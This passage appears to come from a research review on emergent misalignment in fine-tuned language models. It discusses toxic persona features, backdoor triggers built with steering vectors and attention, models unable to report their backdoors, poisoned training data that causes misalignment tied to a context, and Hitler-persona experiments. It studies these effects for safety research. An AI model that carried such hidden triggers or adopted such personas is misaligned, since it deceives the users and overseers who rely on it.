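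### Persona features

Sparse autoencoders are another way to find what a model already contains. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by the text that activates it most.

OpenAI researchers used this method on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active when fine-tuning made the model misaligned. Strengthening the feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* notes that the feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining data.

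*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four open models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. In all four, features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's rules became more active. Features for refusals and for the assistant's identity became less active. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In a Llama model fine-tuned on the harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

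This supports the idea that fine-tuning selects among existing personas. However, the method compares how active existing features are, so it can't find a feature that fine-tuning created. It would have given similar results if training had both strengthened old personas and built new ones.

The features also don't form a single evil character. When three features in Gemma 2 were strengthened separately on the same prompt, one led to declarations of world domination, another to rigid rules for men and women, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. The features that changed most in fine-tuning were not the ones with the largest effects when strengthened.

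Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from models trained on four harmful datasets. After correcting for activations varying much more along some directions than others, they found cosines of 0.03 to 0.27 between datasets. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Nadaf reports much closer agreement, 0.90, between three models trained on different kinds of bad advice, but used a different measure. If the corrected figures are right, different datasets bring out related personas but not the same one.

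### Documents about villains

If fine-tuning only has to activate a persona, text that strongly activates the persona's features might be enough to make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated features linked to misalignment. They found descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination, and sarcastic opinion posts. They had language models write a matching request for each document and tidy up the text while keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning three chat models on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, in a case where 32% of answers were incoherent.

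Next, they had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and replies inspired by the same documents. After training on these pairs, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers at the same learning rate, so the content mattered as well as the format.

The evidence explanation can account for this difference. A villainous reply in the assistant's voice is much better evidence of the assistant's own character than a fan page about a villain, which is something a fan would write. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that the new pairs tie an existing persona to the assistant's role. On the by-product explanation, training on web pages mostly taught the models to write web text, which makes poor chat replies. The many incoherent answers suggest that this was at least part of the problem.

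Human authorship itself is probably not the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the models became broadly misaligned. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, as expected if models treat bad answers as evidence about who wrote them. But the most upvoted answers also caused some, and it is hard to see why they would suggest a malicious author. Partial loss of the models' earlier safety training is a simpler explanation for the misalignment they caused.

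### The same data with a different training method

Two models trained on the same data have received the same evidence, so evidence alone would not explain why they adopt different personas. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, either with LoRA adapters or with full fine-tuning. LoRA led to 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to 0.3%. Changing the learning rate or training longer did not increase misalignment much under full fine-tuning.

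LoRA also moved the activations towards the persona direction (cosine 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them away from it (cosine −0.10). Full fine-tuning on secure code had much the same effect, so the movement away was not a response to bad intent.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to how much the persona helps reduce the training loss. At the start of training, steering the model towards the persona makes insecure code slightly easier to predict, so a small adapter can reduce the loss by strengthening the persona. Full fine-tuning, like a high-rank adapter, can learn the coding habit directly, and by the end of training the persona hardly affects the loss.

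Full fine-tuning is not safe in general, since training on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers. Across four datasets, misalignment after full fine-tuning was higher when the persona still had a larger effect on the loss. Ranking the datasets by how openly harmful they looked gave a different order.

| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Persona's effect on the loss | Misaligned answers |
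|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky finance | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four datasets would be in the right order by chance one time in 24. The researchers also measured the persona's effect after training, so they have not yet shown that it can predict misalignment in advance.

The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning favours the by-product explanation, but the link to the loss partly reconciles it with the belief-updating account. If strengthening a persona lowers the loss, that persona predicts the data better, which counts as evidence for it in the belief-updating account. Training may therefore push the model at first towards the personas the evidence favours, and whether it ends up using them may depend on the capacity of the fine-tuning method. However, before training,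 the slope of the loss along the persona direction was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code. The persona made even secure code easier to predict, so the evidence for it was not specific to bad intent.

The contrast may not hold for other models either. OpenAI researchers had misaligned GPT-4o with full fine-tuning on insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt also steered a 7B model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, whereas steering with random vectors gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%. Presumably training had to move the weights further towards the persona to fit the data despite the steering. This resembles inoculation prompting in reverse, since the steering leaves more for training to learn. The medical advice provided the same evidence about its author with and without the steering, so the increase must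 come from the optimisation.

### Damage to other characters

The role-play experiments in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also count against pure selection, which should leave the model's other characters intact. Costa and Vicente had four models answer a moral values questionnaire in 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. GPT-4o chose either end of the scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Their measure of how consistently a model answers a repeated question in the same role also fell, on average by 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning on any code, but insecure code made it worse.

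Two results count against the idea that a malicious persona leaked into the other roles. A leak should have made the characters more alike, but their average answers moved about 70% further apart. And the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters, while most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they answered without a role.

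To look for damage inside the network, Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions. The ratio is 2 if two directions share the variance equally and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Moving every character towards a villain by the same amount would leave it unchanged. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than before, a fall about 7 percentage points greater than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point, and there was just one training run for each.

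These results favour the by-product explanation, because evidence about the assistant's author is no reason to expect a tour guide's opinions to become cruder. Costa and Vicente think fine-tuning can also make a darker persona more likely, so selection may be part of the explanation.

### Training against the model's own beliefs

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels, from mildly wrong, such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, to extremely wrong, such as having it float in the Gulf of Mexico. When the model was trained on wrong maths answers, its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

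Someone who says the tower is in Madrid may be confused, while someone who says it is floating in the sea is probably joking or lying. More extreme answers should therefore be stronger evidence that the author is dishonest. But the model also gives these answers a lower probability, so training on them changes its weights more, which could by itself produce the same pattern.

Another experiment helps separate these possibilities. The researchers took 12 facts about recent events and taught the model a false version of each in two ways. For one set of training answers, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other set, they described a coherent world in which the claim was true and told the model it knew this. They removed these instructions from the training data. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

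They then used a linear classifier, similar to that of Sturgeon and colleagues, to measure what the models represented as true. Most of the models trained on answers from a coherent world had come to represent the false claim as true. Among the models trained on instructed assertions, the more strongly a model still represented the original fact as true, the more misaligned it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.96.

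These results favour the evidence explanation more clearly than the other recent studies do. An assistant that states something the model represents as false is probably dishonest, but an honest assistant could make the same statement if the model comes to accept it. The same claim in the data can therefore be evidence of a different kind of author, depending on what the model believes.

Measurements of persona directions only partly support the idea that training selects a persona the model already had. Training on wrong answers shifted the model's activations towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. But when the researchers ran the two sets of false answers through the original model, both projected about equally onto the persona directions, even though training on one set caused more misalignment. The researchers attribute the misalignment to the inconsistency between what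 the model states and what it represents as true, which doesn't require the model to infer anything about an author.

Training on the same false answers with a prompt that asks for deliberate falsehoods, as in a party game, would help decide between these explanations. The model would still state things it represents as false, but the answers would no longer suggest that the assistant is dishonest. If the misalignment remained, inconsistency would be the better explanation. If it disappeared, that would favour an inference about the author, although the prompt would also make the answers less surprising.

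## Whether either account explains behaviour that depends on context

Some fine-tuned models change their behaviour only when the prompt contains a cue, such as a code word, a format or a topic. This seems to count against both the offset and belief-updating accounts. If fine-tuning adds a vector to the activations on every prompt, the model's behaviour should change on every prompt. A model that believes its speaker is malicious shouldn't lose that belief just because the next question is about money instead of code.

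### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues tested the offset account on a version of the risk task with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue (the trigger) switches on. Gemma 3 12B again had to choose between a gamble and a safe option, but now the target answer was the gamble if the trigger was present and the safe option if it wasn't. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on this task. They also trained a single steering vector, which they added at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present.

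On new scenarios of the same kind, the model with the vector chose correctly almost every time, which is surprising because the vector is the same in both cases. The model with an adapter also chose correctly almost every time.

Neither the adapters nor the vectors enabled Gemma to report what it had learned. On the out-of-context test, which consists of asking the model whether it has a backdoor, both scored below the original model when averaged over four triggers. Betley, Bao and colleagues had obtained better results on this test in their original experiments.

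### How attention can supply the condition

A constant vector can have a conditional effect because later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. In an attention head, the current token has a query vector q, and each token j that it can attend to has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The score for token j is

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^(sⱼ). The head then outputs the weighted average of the values, after one more matrix multiplication.

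If a steering vector changes the query by r, the attention score for each token j changes by r·kⱼ/√d, where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the key dimension. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out in *Don't Lose Focus* that attention changes only if this amount differs between tokens, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The effect of a constant r therefore depends on the keys, which depend on the prompt.

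For example, suppose a prompt has ten tokens that all have an attention score of 0, so each gets 10% of the attention. One token is the trigger, whose value contributes 2 towards a risky choice, and the other values contribute nothing. Adding a steering vector pushes directly towards safety by 1, but also changes the query so that the trigger's score rises to 4. The trigger's share of the attention then becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86%.

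| Prompt | Attention to trigger | Push from the head | Direct push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, no vector | 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Trigger, with vector | 86% | 1.72 | −1 | 0.72 |
| No trigger, no vector | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trigger, with vector | – | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the vector, the model chooses the risky option when the trigger is present and the safe option when it is absent. If the vector had raised all ten scores by 4, the trigger would still have received 10% of the attention, and the model would have chosen the safe option in both cases.

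The same reasoning applies to an adapter that adds its vector at every token, which changes the keys as well as the query. If every key changes by c, the product of query and key becomes

(q + r)·(kⱼ + c) = q·kⱼ + r·kⱼ + q·c + r·c.

The last two terms are the same for every token, so they cancel in the softmax, and only r·kⱼ can redirect attention. *DISCO* (2025) proves the general result that adding a vector to the keys leaves attention unchanged, while adding one to the queries shifts attention towards tokens whose keys align with it. (The algebra leaves out the rescaling that models apply to the residual stream before each attention layer.)

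Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind for the backdoor. The trigger's value may already point towards risk in the base model, and the trained vector may only need to make the last token's query match the trigger's key. To test this, they ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries, from a chosen layer through the final layer, with those of the base model. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

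This is good evidence that the backdoor needs the changed queries, but it doesn't establish the rest of the explanation. The extra attention might go to another token that has already absorbed information about the trigger, and the experiment doesn't test whether the trigger's value points towards risk. Measuring the attention weights and swapping the trigger's value for another would test both. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

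Steering vectors usually don't depend on redirecting attention, at least when they control refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) held all attention weights at their unsteered levels in three families of models, and the steering vectors lost only 8.83% of their effect. The vectors worked mainly through the value vectors in attention. But a refusal vector is meant to work on every prompt, so steering toward refusal doesn't require picking out a particular token.

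Feed-forward layers could also make the effect of a constant vector depend on a trigger. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, t + o − 1), where t is 1 if information about the trigger has reached the token and o is 1 if the offset is present, and each is otherwise 0. The unit is active only when both are 1. In principle, almost any nonlinear part of the network could create this dependence, and the query test is the main reason to favour attention here.

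Other work suggests that triggers rely on circuits the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger, and compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally carry the output language. In an 8B model, heads in both groups made up 33% to 43% of all the heads in at least one group. If the groups are equal in size, each shares about 50% to 60% of its heads with the other. That fits the offset account's claim that fine-tuning uses existing circuits, though many heads belong to only one group.

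### What the failed self-report leaves open

The backdoor experiment counters a simple objection to the offset account, but it cannot show that offsets are sufficient for out-of-context reasoning (OOCR). Choosing correctly in new scenarios of the same format is ordinary generalisation. Reporting the backdoor would have been OOCR, and the vectors did not produce such reports. Wang and colleagues note that this failure doesn't show that offsets are insufficient either, because the adapters also failed, so there was no OOCR for a vector to reproduce.

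The trained steering vector proves that a constant solution to the backdoor task exists, but the adapters may have found one that varies with the input. The researchers compared adapter outputs on 40 tokens but left the backdoor task out of that comparison.

If attention supplies the condition, that would help explain why the model can't describe its backdoor. A question about backdoors doesn't contain the trigger, so the changed query has nothing to match and only the direct push towards safety remains. The base model also has no obvious direction for "takes risks after this trigger", which is a relation between a cue and a behaviour, whereas the vector in the ordinary risk task strengthens a concept that people have many words for.

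The self-reports that Kutsyk and Zieliński obtained by training a second adapter do not necessarily contradict this, even though most of their models also had triggers. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored each report against a description of the behaviour. For the model that switches to French after a marker, the description mentions the switch but not the marker. A model could therefore pass without being able to say when the behaviour occurs, which is what the backdoor question tests.

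### When fine-tuning attention acts like steering

Wang and colleagues put their adapters only on the MLPs, so training could not change how the model computes queries, keys and values. Many fine-tuning runs do change this. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, an analysis from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, asks which of these changes resemble steering. It uses linear attention, a simplified form that omits the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. Apart from a constant factor, the head's output at token i is

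Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) W_O W_V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the input from token j, W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix. A rank-one update baᵀ to one of the head's matrices adds b, multiplied by a·x, to that matrix's output.

If the update is to the value matrix, the output changes by

[Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)(a·xⱼ)] W_O b.

Everything in the square brackets is a single number, so the change always lies along W_O b. An update to the output matrix likewise produces changes only along b. If the update is to the query matrix, the output changes by

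(a·xᵢ) Σⱼ (b·kⱼ) W_O W_V xⱼ.

This is a mixture of the information already in the prompt's tokens, weighted by how well their keys match b, so its direction can differ from prompt to prompt. The same is true of updates to the key matrix.

The paper proves that rank-one updates to the value or output matrix shift the residual stream along one fixed direction whatever the data, while updates to the query or key matrix do not. In its experiments, query and key updates produced more varied shifts and needed larger weight changes to affect behaviour as much as value and output updates did. When training could change all the attention matrices, the query and key updates still contributed meaningfully, and the combined effect of the two kinds of update was not the sum of their separate effects.

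As with the rank-one MLP adapters, though, the strength can still vary, so even a value update can have a strong effect when a cue is present and almost none when it is absent. Conditional behaviour therefore doesn't rule out fine-tuning working along a single direction. It would be stronger evidence against the offset account if the direction itself changed from prompt to prompt, which updates to queries and keys allow.

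These proofs cover rank-one updates in a simplified network, but real models have a softmax and many layers. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats the question more generally and concludes that steering is equivalent to a weight update only if it modifies activations throughout the model. If so, a vector at one layer may reproduce the effect of a single-layer adapter but not describe full fine-tuning well.

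### A persona behind a tag

The belief-updating account can easily explain the effect of some cues, because they are evidence about the speaker. In the Terminator films, the robot is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995, so a model that knows the films should distinguish between the two years. Berczi and colleagues put examples about the Terminator in the prompt and varied the year. With 1984, Llama 3.3 70B gave evil answers about 30% of the time after 32 examples, and GPT-4.1 reached 70% to 79%. With 1995, both stayed between about 2% and 8%.

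The effect of a meaningless tag is harder to explain. The researchers filled a prompt with equal numbers of facts about Hitler and ordinary assistant answers, and put start and end markers around only the Hitler facts. The model identified as Hitler nearly every time when a question had the same markers, but stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. Moving the markers to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern. In both versions, the model responded to the tagged examples sooner than to the untagged ones, so the markers seem to do more than label two groups.

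They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on tagged facts about Hitler mixed with the model's own ordinary answers. When the prompt included the tag, this model identified as Hitler 60% of the time. The rate fell to 0% when the prompt also contained tagged counter-evidence, in which the speaker answers as an AI assistant, but rose to 72% when the counter-evidence had no tag.

In an earlier version of their report, Berczi and colleagues write the log-odds of a persona as the sum of a prior, a term for fine-tuning and a term for the prompt. A single sum can't describe both results. If the 0% means none out of 100 answers, the tagged counter-evidence lowered the log-odds by nearly 4 or more, while the untagged counter-evidence raised them by 0.5. The researchers therefore suggest that the model keeps two separate posteriors, P(Hitler | tag) and P(Hitler | no tag), and that evidence in one format updates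 only one of them.

Separate posteriors explain why the untagged answers don't weaken the persona, but not why they strengthen it. If untagged answers don't affect the model's behaviour when the tag is present, the rate should stay at 60%. The researchers say the untagged answers increase the relative evidence for the triggered persona, but if the two posteriors are separate, evidence for one isn't weighed against evidence for the other. The increase may be due to chance. Their other experiments used 100 answers per condition, and at that sample size a gap of 12 points or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The question-and-answer format may also have strengthened the persona, as the researchers suggest it did at first in their untagged models.

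A defender of the belief-updating account can do better by supposing that the model has beliefs about the tag itself. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to "Hitler with the tag, assistant without it", about 17% to the reverse, and the rest to "always the assistant". Untagged assistant answers rule out the reverse, which raises the probability of Hitler with the tag to 0.60/0.83, or 72%.

That matches the observed rate exactly, but only because of the choice of prior. Training on tagged Hitler facts doesn't justify giving the reverse rule a probability of one-sixth. If that sixth were assigned to "always Hitler" instead, and the gated rule had 43%, the starting rate would still be 60%, but the same evidence would lower it to 52%. So if the account can include any rule connecting tags to personas, it can fit a rise, a fall or no change.

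The problem grows with the number of cues. Ten cues that can each be present or absent give 1,024 possible contexts, and an account that allows a separate posterior for each context can fit any result. A stricter version would let each cue add a fixed amount to the log-odds, which takes only eleven numbers, one for each cue and one for the baseline. Researchers could test this version by measuring the effect of each cue alone and then checking whether the cues combine as predicted. For example, if the log-odds of the persona start at −6, a cue that adds 3 raises its probability to about 5% and a cue that adds 4 raises it to about 12%, so the two together should raise it to about 73%.

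The tagged results may also have a simpler explanation. A tagged question looks more like the tagged examples in the prompt than the untagged ones, so a model that copies the answers to similar questions would answer as an assistant after tagged counter-evidence and largely ignore the rest. All these rates also measure only the name and biography the model gives. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged the false beliefs of their fine-tuned historical characters, the model maintained them only 14% of the time.

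### Misalignment near the training data

Researchers built the cue into the data on purpose in these experiments, but *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, shows that fine-tuning can also create one by accident. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, always in a fish dish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

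Another experiment trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that system prompt was still 22.3%. When the model was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, the rate under the same prompt was 0.41%.

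A uniform shift in belief could, in principle, produce behaviour that seems to depend on context. Suppose that the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −10 for ordinary questions and −7 for questions about fish, and fine-tuning adds 4 to both. Both rates of misaligned answers start below 0.1%, then rise to 0.25% for ordinary questions and 4.7% for questions about fish, so the shift would seem to affect only the fish questions. But it should leave the gap in log-odds between the two kinds of question unchanged, whatever data the model trains on.

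The reported rates suggest that the gap changes with the training data. For GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, cues from the coding context raise misalignment from 20% to 65%, a gap of 2.0 in log-odds. When 10% of the training data is ordinary chat, the gap between standard questions and the Python template is at least 4.4. The prompts may differ somewhat, and averages over several questions convert only roughly to log-odds, but the difference between the two gaps is large.

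Dubiński and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of fine-tuning. A model can fit bad examples by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse in contexts like those examples. Ordinary chat data penalise the general change but have little effect on the contextual one. They think the two changes may have separate representations, and cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad and narrow misalignment are different directions in the activations. This is only indirect support, because narrow misalignment stays within the training domain, whereas a model trained on poisonous recipes gives bad advice about earning money when the sea comes up.

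One result fits the belief-updating account especially poorly. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for a security class looked aligned on standard questions. But when the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The misalignment therefore appeared in the context that was meant to excuse the code. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapper, and the effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

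The cues often have little to do with what the prompt means. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the model then almost never identified as Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The model also identified as Hitler at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, even though that instruction is evidence against the speaker being one. A prompt asking it to be funny when roleplaying had no effect in some training runs and raised the rate to 90% in others. All the runs used the same data, so differences in evidence can't explain why their results varied.

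*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can confine a trait to contexts that contain the prompt. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next reduces this effect, presumably because no single wording is then a reliable cue. Part of what looks like explaining away bad examples may therefore be a learned link between the trait and the prompt's wording. But the prompt's content must matter too, since Tan and colleagues found that a prompt merely describing an assistant that writes code did not prevent misalignment.

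Dubiński and colleagues also tried training data that the inoculation prompt should explain more fully. They had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When they tested it with that prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In further experiments, conditional misalignment was higher when the model assigned lower probability to the training answers. This fits an explanation of inoculation based on surprise rather than evidence.

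Adding written reasoning to the training answers, such as a remark that the user wants a wrong answer, reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. This result supports the evidence explanation less than it first seems to, because most of the improvement didn't depend on the model reading an innocent motive. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers from the same data, the rate was already down to 6.3%.

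## What each account predicts about scale and reach

The three accounts explain many of the same results, so this section compares what they predict about models and datasets that their proponents did not use. The predictions concern scale, meaning how out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) changes as models grow, and reach, meaning how far a model's conclusions can go beyond its training data.

According to the offset account, OOCR needs only a vector the width of the residual stream, which is 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5-14B. A small adapter should therefore be enough at any model size, and OOCR should be limited by which concepts the base model represents. A vector can strengthen the representation of Tokyo, but if the model has no representation of some village, later layers have nothing from which to infer its country or a local dish. Larger models should do better because they represent more concepts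 and connect each one to more facts.

In the earlier idealised model of belief updating with two personas, the important quantities are the prior probability of a persona and the likelihood ratio of each example. Larger models presumably predict different kinds of speaker more accurately, which would make the ratio larger. The table gives the number of examples needed to raise a persona's probability above 50%, with a learning rate of 1 for gradient descent.

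| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 5 | about 60 |
| 5% | 3 | 3 | about 17 |
| 1% | 9 | 3 | about 20 |

A familiar persona starts with a higher prior, which gives it a bigger advantage under gradient descent than under Bayes' rule. The change under gradient descent is also abrupt. In the first row, it takes about 50 examples to get from 1% to 10%, and only about ten more to reach 50%. A smaller learning rate would increase all these example counts by roughly the same factor.

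In the fact-linking account, a new fact is useful only if the model already has the mechanisms to draw conclusions from it. Larger models have seen more facts in use, so they should draw more conclusions. But Huang and colleagues' mathematics applies equally to true and false associations, so larger models should also make more unfounded inferences.

The last column of the next table separates predictions that proponents have made from those inferred here.

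| Account | Prediction | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | One vector or a small adapter is enough | Wang and colleagues for Gemma 3 12B; inferred for other sizes |
| Offset | Training can't reach a concept the base model lacks | Inferred from their hypothesis |
| Offset | Larger models do better because they have richer concepts | Inferred |
| Belief updating | Larger models need fewer examples | Inferred |
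| Belief updating | The change is sudden once there is enough evidence | Bigelow and colleagues for prompts; inferred for training |
| Belief updating | Well-known personas are easiest to reach | Berczi and colleagues for prompts; inferred for training |
| Belief updating | The same amount of bad data spreads further if it covers several subjects | Nadaf |
| Fact linking | New facts support conclusions only if earlier training taught the model how to use such facts | Feng and colleagues |
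| Fact linking | False links generalise as readily as true ones | Huang and colleagues |
| Fact linking | Larger models draw more conclusions of both kinds | Inferred |

Nadaf's own test of the prediction about several subjects found a smaller effect than the threshold set in advance.

### Chatbot descriptions and the size of GPT-3

The oldest data on scale come from Berglund and colleagues, who tested four sizes of GPT-3 on their invented chatbots, from ada to the largest, davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. In these runs, the training data also included 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots, so the scores are higher than the 17% that davinci reached from descriptions alone. The table shows accuracy with one of their prompts.

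| Task | ada | babbage | curie | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed phrase | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Give a country's calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Report the sentiment | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Extract a name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

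The average over all seven tasks rises from 10% for ada to 14% for babbage, 29% for curie and 37% for davinci. But one task is to reply with a fixed phrase ("I am helpful, harmless, and honest") that appears in the description, so a model can succeed by reciting it. Without this task, the averages are about 2% for ada and babbage, 18% for curie and 25% for davinci. So the two smallest models could do almost nothing with a description except repeat part of it.

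The same breakdown for LLaMA-1 shows much less improvement with size. The 13B model was better than the 7B model at repeating the phrase (98% against 76%) and at reporting sentiment (35% against 15%), but worse at giving opposites (31% against 51%). Over all seven tasks, the averages were 23% and 22%.

Part of the improvement in GPT-3 has little to do with OOCR. Smaller models also did worse when the prompt described the tasks, and a model that hasn't learned a country's calling code can't give it, however well it can use the chatbot's description. Berglund and colleagues also found that larger models needed less data, both to recall the descriptions and to act on them. The belief-updating account predicts this, but a larger model would learn faster under the other two accounts as well. The descriptions also state each chatbot's behaviour outright, so the models did not have to infer a persona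 from weak hints.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

*Connecting the Dots* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, after training them on the same data for four inductive tasks. The comparison left out the Functions task because of the cost. GPT-4 had the higher average score on all four tasks.

GPT-4 may have done better on Locations simply because it learned each city's position more precisely. Its error on distances to cities outside the training data was about 180 km, against about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, the two models fitted the training distribution about equally well, so GPT-4 must have been better at using what it had learned. These three tasks are the study's best evidence that scale helps with OOCR itself.

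The results on coins are mixed. GPT-3.5 could usually identify which way a biased coin leaned, but not whether a coin was biased at all. GPT-4 did very well on both questions, but was no better than GPT-3.5 on the harder question of whether the bias was 70% or 80%. Every model favored 80%, and only the strength of this preference showed which coin the model had been trained on. The strength indicated the correct coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, but at GPT-3.5's success rate, eight out of eight would happen about half the time.

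The models also exaggerated the coins' biases. After training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they all predicted heads with more than 90% probability, whereas a Bayesian would have ended up near 80%. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that earlier training had made the models overconfident, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service did something the researchers couldn't see. If earlier training is the cause, belief updating in these models depends on that training as well as on their size.

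The study's remaining task, Parity Learning, uses eight variables with random names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each training example states whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. After training, the model has to give the value of a single variable. There are 256 possible assignments, and an ideal reasoner could rule out about half of those remaining with each informative example, so about a dozen examples would usually be enough. GPT-3.5 trained on 32,000 examples and then assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%.

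This kind of problem is usually hard because no single sum reveals any one variable. Here, however, a variable could appear twice in a sum and cancel out. About 18% of five-term sums reduce to a single variable this way, so a model could learn something about individual variables without combining examples.

Treutlein and colleagues also trained two sizes of Llama 3 on this task, which avoids comparing models with unknown differences in design. The 8B model was better at stating a variable's value, while the 70B model was better at using the value in code, for example to decide which of two words a program would print. Under the offset account, the 70B model could be better at using a concept because it has richer connections, but this leaves unexplained why those connections did not also help it state the value.

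Some failures are hard to explain on any of the accounts. GPT-3.5 gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time, but it seemed unable to define x + 5, often suggesting x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Both functions are simple, and in a separate experiment GPT-3.5 could even define x + 883. The researchers mention noise, the models' earlier training and interference from other functions in the same run as possible causes.

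GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, even though the training settings were chosen using only GPT-3.5. This is only tentative evidence that scale helps, because the two models may also differ in design and fine-tuning method, and GPT-4 had fewer training runs.

Progress is easier to see in combining known facts than in inductive OOCR. Evans describes GPT-3 as much weaker at multi-hop reasoning than recent models. Evans's March 2026 reading list includes four works on inductive OOCR, all from 2024 or 2025. In one of them, Wang and colleagues tested the offset account on a single model size, so we can't tell from their results whether larger models learn simple vectors more or less often.

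### Emergent misalignment by model size

Emergent misalignment does not seem to require a very large model. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, about 24% of the 7B model's answers and 22% of the 32B model's were misaligned. The results don't suggest that larger models are more susceptible, though the two experiments may have used different settings.

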